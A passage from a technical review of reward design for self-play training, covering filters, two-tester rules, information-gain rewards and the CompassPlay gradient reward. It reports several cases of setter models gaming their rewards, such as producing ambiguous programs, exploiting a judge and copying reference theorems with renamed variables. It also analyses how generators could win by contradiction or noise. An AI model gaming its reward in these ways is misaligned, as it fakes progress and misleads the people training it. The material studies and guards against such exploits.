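Bailey and colleagues added a judge, the Guide, which scores each theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target. They multiplied the solve-rate reward by that score. The share of "or" conclusions then stayed close to the share in the target problems, and a curve fitted to the results projected an eventual solve rate 7% above that of ordinary reinforcement learning. But the researchers based the Guide's instructions on faults they had found in theorems from a long trial run. A setter might still have exploited a fault that the instructions didn't cover, as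 Salimi and colleagues' generator exploited its judge.

### Filtering problems before rewarding them

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that filtering problems matters more than the reward. Their setter wrote short Python programs, and the solver had to predict what each would print. The setter earned 1 minus the solve rate, with no exception for problems that were never solved, so the reward closely resembles a reward for survival. The filter admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran and printed the same output twice.

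They varied the rewards for both roles. In some runs they measured the solve rate against the program's real output, and in others against the output the setter claimed. They rewarded the solver either for correct answers or for agreement among its 16 attempts. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14.

| Answer used to measure the solve rate | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy with the filter | Accuracy without it |
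|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Correct answers | 0.71 | 0.002 |
| Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| Setter's claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.007 |
| Setter's claim | Correct answers | not reported | 0.006 |

Without the filter, the setter produced programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer. These programs had no single right answer, so even solvers rewarded for correct answers learned nothing useful from them. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language that cannot produce ambiguous outputs. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for correct answers stayed near their starting accuracy, but those rewarded for agreement still got worse because their attempts could all converge on the same wrong answer.

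The filter had to be fairly strict. In runs where the setter's claim set the solve rate and the solver was rewarded for agreement, accuracy was 0.651 when the filter admitted 20% of the programs that failed the check, but 0.004 when it admitted 40%. Even with the strictest filter, progress eventually stopped, and late in training fewer than 1% of the setter's programs entered the pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the setter's limited ability to produce new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the filter. When they loosened the filter slightly after 150 steps, final accuracy was lower than with the strict filter.

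A program with no definite output resembles a vague rival hypothesis. The Python filter ran each program, whereas the falsifiability checks in current research agents mostly examine a hypothesis's wording, and that difference probably matters. But the filter could not have caught Bailey and colleagues' convoluted theorems, because a proof checker could check them without difficulty.

In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reward a setter for writing planning problems, such as finding the cheapest production schedule, only if established optimisation software can solve them. The size of the reward depends on the problem's structure, for example on how many constraints share variables. They report that this worked better than a reward based on the solve rate.

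### Applying the remedy to rival hypotheses

A designer can apply these ideas to rival hypotheses by treating refuting a rival like solving a problem. A filter like Pu and colleagues' would reward a rival only if some available experiment could refute it. A scheme like PAIRED's would use two testers, the present one and a stronger one with better instruments or more time, and reward the generator when only the stronger one refutes the rival.

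An empty rival such as "some unmeasured factor matters" fails the filter because no experiment can refute it. It also earns nothing under the two-tester rule, because neither tester refutes it. The two-tester rule also gives the generator a reason to find weaknesses in the current test.

But the two-tester rule rewards only false rivals. Suppose the stronger tester refutes a false rival 90% of the time and the current one 40%. The generator then earns 0.5 on average. If the rival is true, each tester refutes it only by mistake, say 5% of the time, and the generator earns 0 on average, the same as for an empty rival.

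The history of astronomy shows how perverse this rule would be. It would have rewarded Le Verrier for proposing Vulcan, because early observers failed to refute the planet's existence and astronomers with eclipse photographs later did. It would have given him nothing for proposing Neptune, which nobody could refute because it exists.

The rule that gives a reward of 1 − s only when s is strictly between 0 and 1 has the same fault. If eight independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly refuting a true rival, there is a 66% chance that none of them refutes it and it gets no reward. It is rewarded only when at least one test is wrong, and its average reward is 0.29. A false rival that each test has a 26% chance of refuting gets an average reward of 0.65.

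The remedy works for mazes because an unsolvable maze is useless for training, and when the antagonist reaches the goal, it proves that the maze can be solved. But whether anyone refutes a hypothesis depends on what the world is like as well as on what the hypothesis forbids. A true hypothesis can forbid many results and never be refuted, because none of them occur.

### What could have refuted it

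A designer should therefore ask whether a different result could have refuted a rival, without requiring that anyone actually refuted it. The overwatering rival in the greenhouse predicts that the fed plants will not turn green. If they stay yellow, its survival deserves credit because green plants would have refuted it. The rival "several interacting stresses" deserves no credit because it would have survived either result.

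The one real advantage of requiring actual refutation is that it proves the adjudicator is willing to call the rival refuted. A generator can name in advance a result that would refute its rival, then argue that the rival survives when that result arrives. The designer can guard against this by giving the adjudicator several invented reports before the real trial, some with green plants and some with yellow, and letting the generator defend its rival against each. If the rival survived every invented report, surviving the real trial would earn no reward. This would also expose a generator that patches its rival to fit any result, provided the generator couldn't tell the invented reports from the real one.

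A rival that forbids only blue leaves is still refutable in this sense, so the designer also needs to consider how likely the forbidden results were. Let q be the probability that the main hypothesis gives to the results the rival forbids. The generator earns q if its rival survives and 0 otherwise. If the main hypothesis gives green leaves a 90% chance, the overwatering rival, which forbids green leaves, earns 0.9 for surviving, while the blue-leaf rival earns almost nothing. If overwatering is the cause and keeps the plants yellow 90% of the time, the overwatering rival earns 0.81 on average.

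This reward can still favor predictions unrelated to the rival hypothesis. If the main hypothesis gives the right probabilities, a rival survives with probability 1 − q, so its average reward is q(1 − q), the same formula that Rutherford and colleagues use for mazes. The average peaks when q is one half, so a generator would earn the most on average by predicting something like a coin toss. For example, it might claim that several interacting stresses will leave an even number of yellow leaves on the fed plants. This prediction could easily fail, and it earns 0.25 on average, but it has nothing to do with the stresses. It is similar to Wei and colleagues' test that passes at random. The designer would need a relevance check like POPPER's to exclude it.

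A rival hypothesis that no available experiment could refute may later be tested and supported, as the Copernican system was. Recording it and delaying the reward until a test exists therefore seems better than deducting points, although a generator trained on immediate rewards would still learn to avoid such rivals.

### Paying for what a test teaches

A designer could stop rewarding survival and instead reward the generator for how much a test between its rival and the main hypothesis is expected to change people's beliefs. Statisticians call this the expected information gain, the average amount by which a result reduces uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, the amount learned by settling a question between two equally likely answers.

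Suppose people initially consider the main hypothesis and the rival equally probable, and the main hypothesis gives green leaves a 90% chance.

| Rival | Its probability for green leaves | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cold roots, a copy of the main prediction | 90% | 0 bits |
| A hedged rival | 50% | 0.15 bits |
| Overwatering | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| "Nitrogen always turns leaves yellow" | 0% | 0.76 bits |

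The calculation uses only the forecasts and the starting probabilities, so true and false rivals with the same forecast get equal rewards. This avoids the objection to PAIRED's rule. The calculation also gives no reward to a copy and little to a hedge.

The claim in the last row, that nitrogen always turns leaves yellow, is absurd, but it earns the highest reward because it contradicts the main hypothesis most sharply. A generator could exploit this by reversing whatever the main hypothesis predicts, without knowing anything about plants.

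Rewarding the generator for the change in belief that actually occurs would make this worse. If the main hypothesis is right, the plants turn green 90% of the time, and each time they do, belief in the absurd rival falls from 50% to zero. The generator would earn about 0.96 bits on average, mostly for being refuted. This reward would strongly encourage the all-black swan hypothesis, which a survival reward would at least discourage.

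An adjudicator could give the absurd rival a starting probability of 1%, which would cut its expected gain to 0.03 bits. But a surprising true rival that the adjudicator also rated at 1% would lose as much. A rival can also gain by predicting noise. With equal starting probabilities, a rival that confidently predicts an even number of yellow leaves has an expected gain of 0.31 bits.

Expected information gain is therefore better for choosing experiments than for setting the generator's reward. For the reward, the designer could return to the logarithm of the rival's probability for the result divided by the adjudicator's. Suppose the adjudicator gives green leaves a 90% chance. If that is correct, a rival that gives them 1% loses 3.8 points on average. If the overwatering rival's forecast of 10% is correct instead, that rival gains 1.8 points on average, even though nobody refutes it. If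 the adjudicator gives a coin toss even odds, any forecast other than 50% loses points on average. An ignorant generator therefore can't expect to gain from contradiction or noise, as long as the adjudicator's forecasts are good.

### Teaching the same lesson twice

*CompassPlay* provides evidence of another way to exploit a reward for teaching. The method estimates how much a proposed problem would help the solver with a set of reference problems. It calculates one gradient for the proposed problem and one for the reference set. A gradient is the direction in which small changes to the model's weights would increase its error fastest, so if the two gradients point the same way, training on the proposed problem should also reduce the error on the reference problems. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they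 are at right angles.

In coding tasks, where the setter never saw the reference problems, this worked better than rewarding difficulty. Average accuracy was 1.5 percentage points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics, over three runs of each method. In theorem proving, the setter saw the theorem whose proof served as the reference and learned to copy that theorem. By the 75th round, 96% of its eligible theorems were near-copies, many with only the names changed. Under a reward for difficulty, fewer than 1% were near-copies.

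The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the wording differed from the original, and copying fell below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 of the target theorems, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. That difference is small for single runs, though the new method reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time. Rewarding different wording alone did worse than rewarding difficulty, so novelty helped only when combined with a measure of what the solver learned from the problem.

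It is possible to measure directly how much a solver learns from the proposed problems, but this takes a lot of computing time. A method called SOAR trains a copy of the solver on each group of problems and rewards the setter for the copy's improvement on reference problems. When the researchers rebuilt SOAR to compare it with their own method, it used more computing time and ended with lower accuracy. However, they ran it only once and had to change the original method in several ways.

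A generator of rivals could copy in the same way if the designer rewarded changes in belief. Suppose a test of the overwatering rival has already earned a reward. The generator could then propose "waterlogged soil has harmed the roots". If an adjudicator treated this as a new hypothesis and gave it a starting probability of 50%, the next test could earn a second reward for the same finding. A penalty for similar wording would catch a rival with only the names changed, but it could miss a paraphrase like this one. The designer could instead score every new rival on all earlier results before setting its starting probability, as AutoCog scores its theories on every past experiment. A reworded version of a refuted rival would then start near zero, so refuting it again would earn almost no reward.
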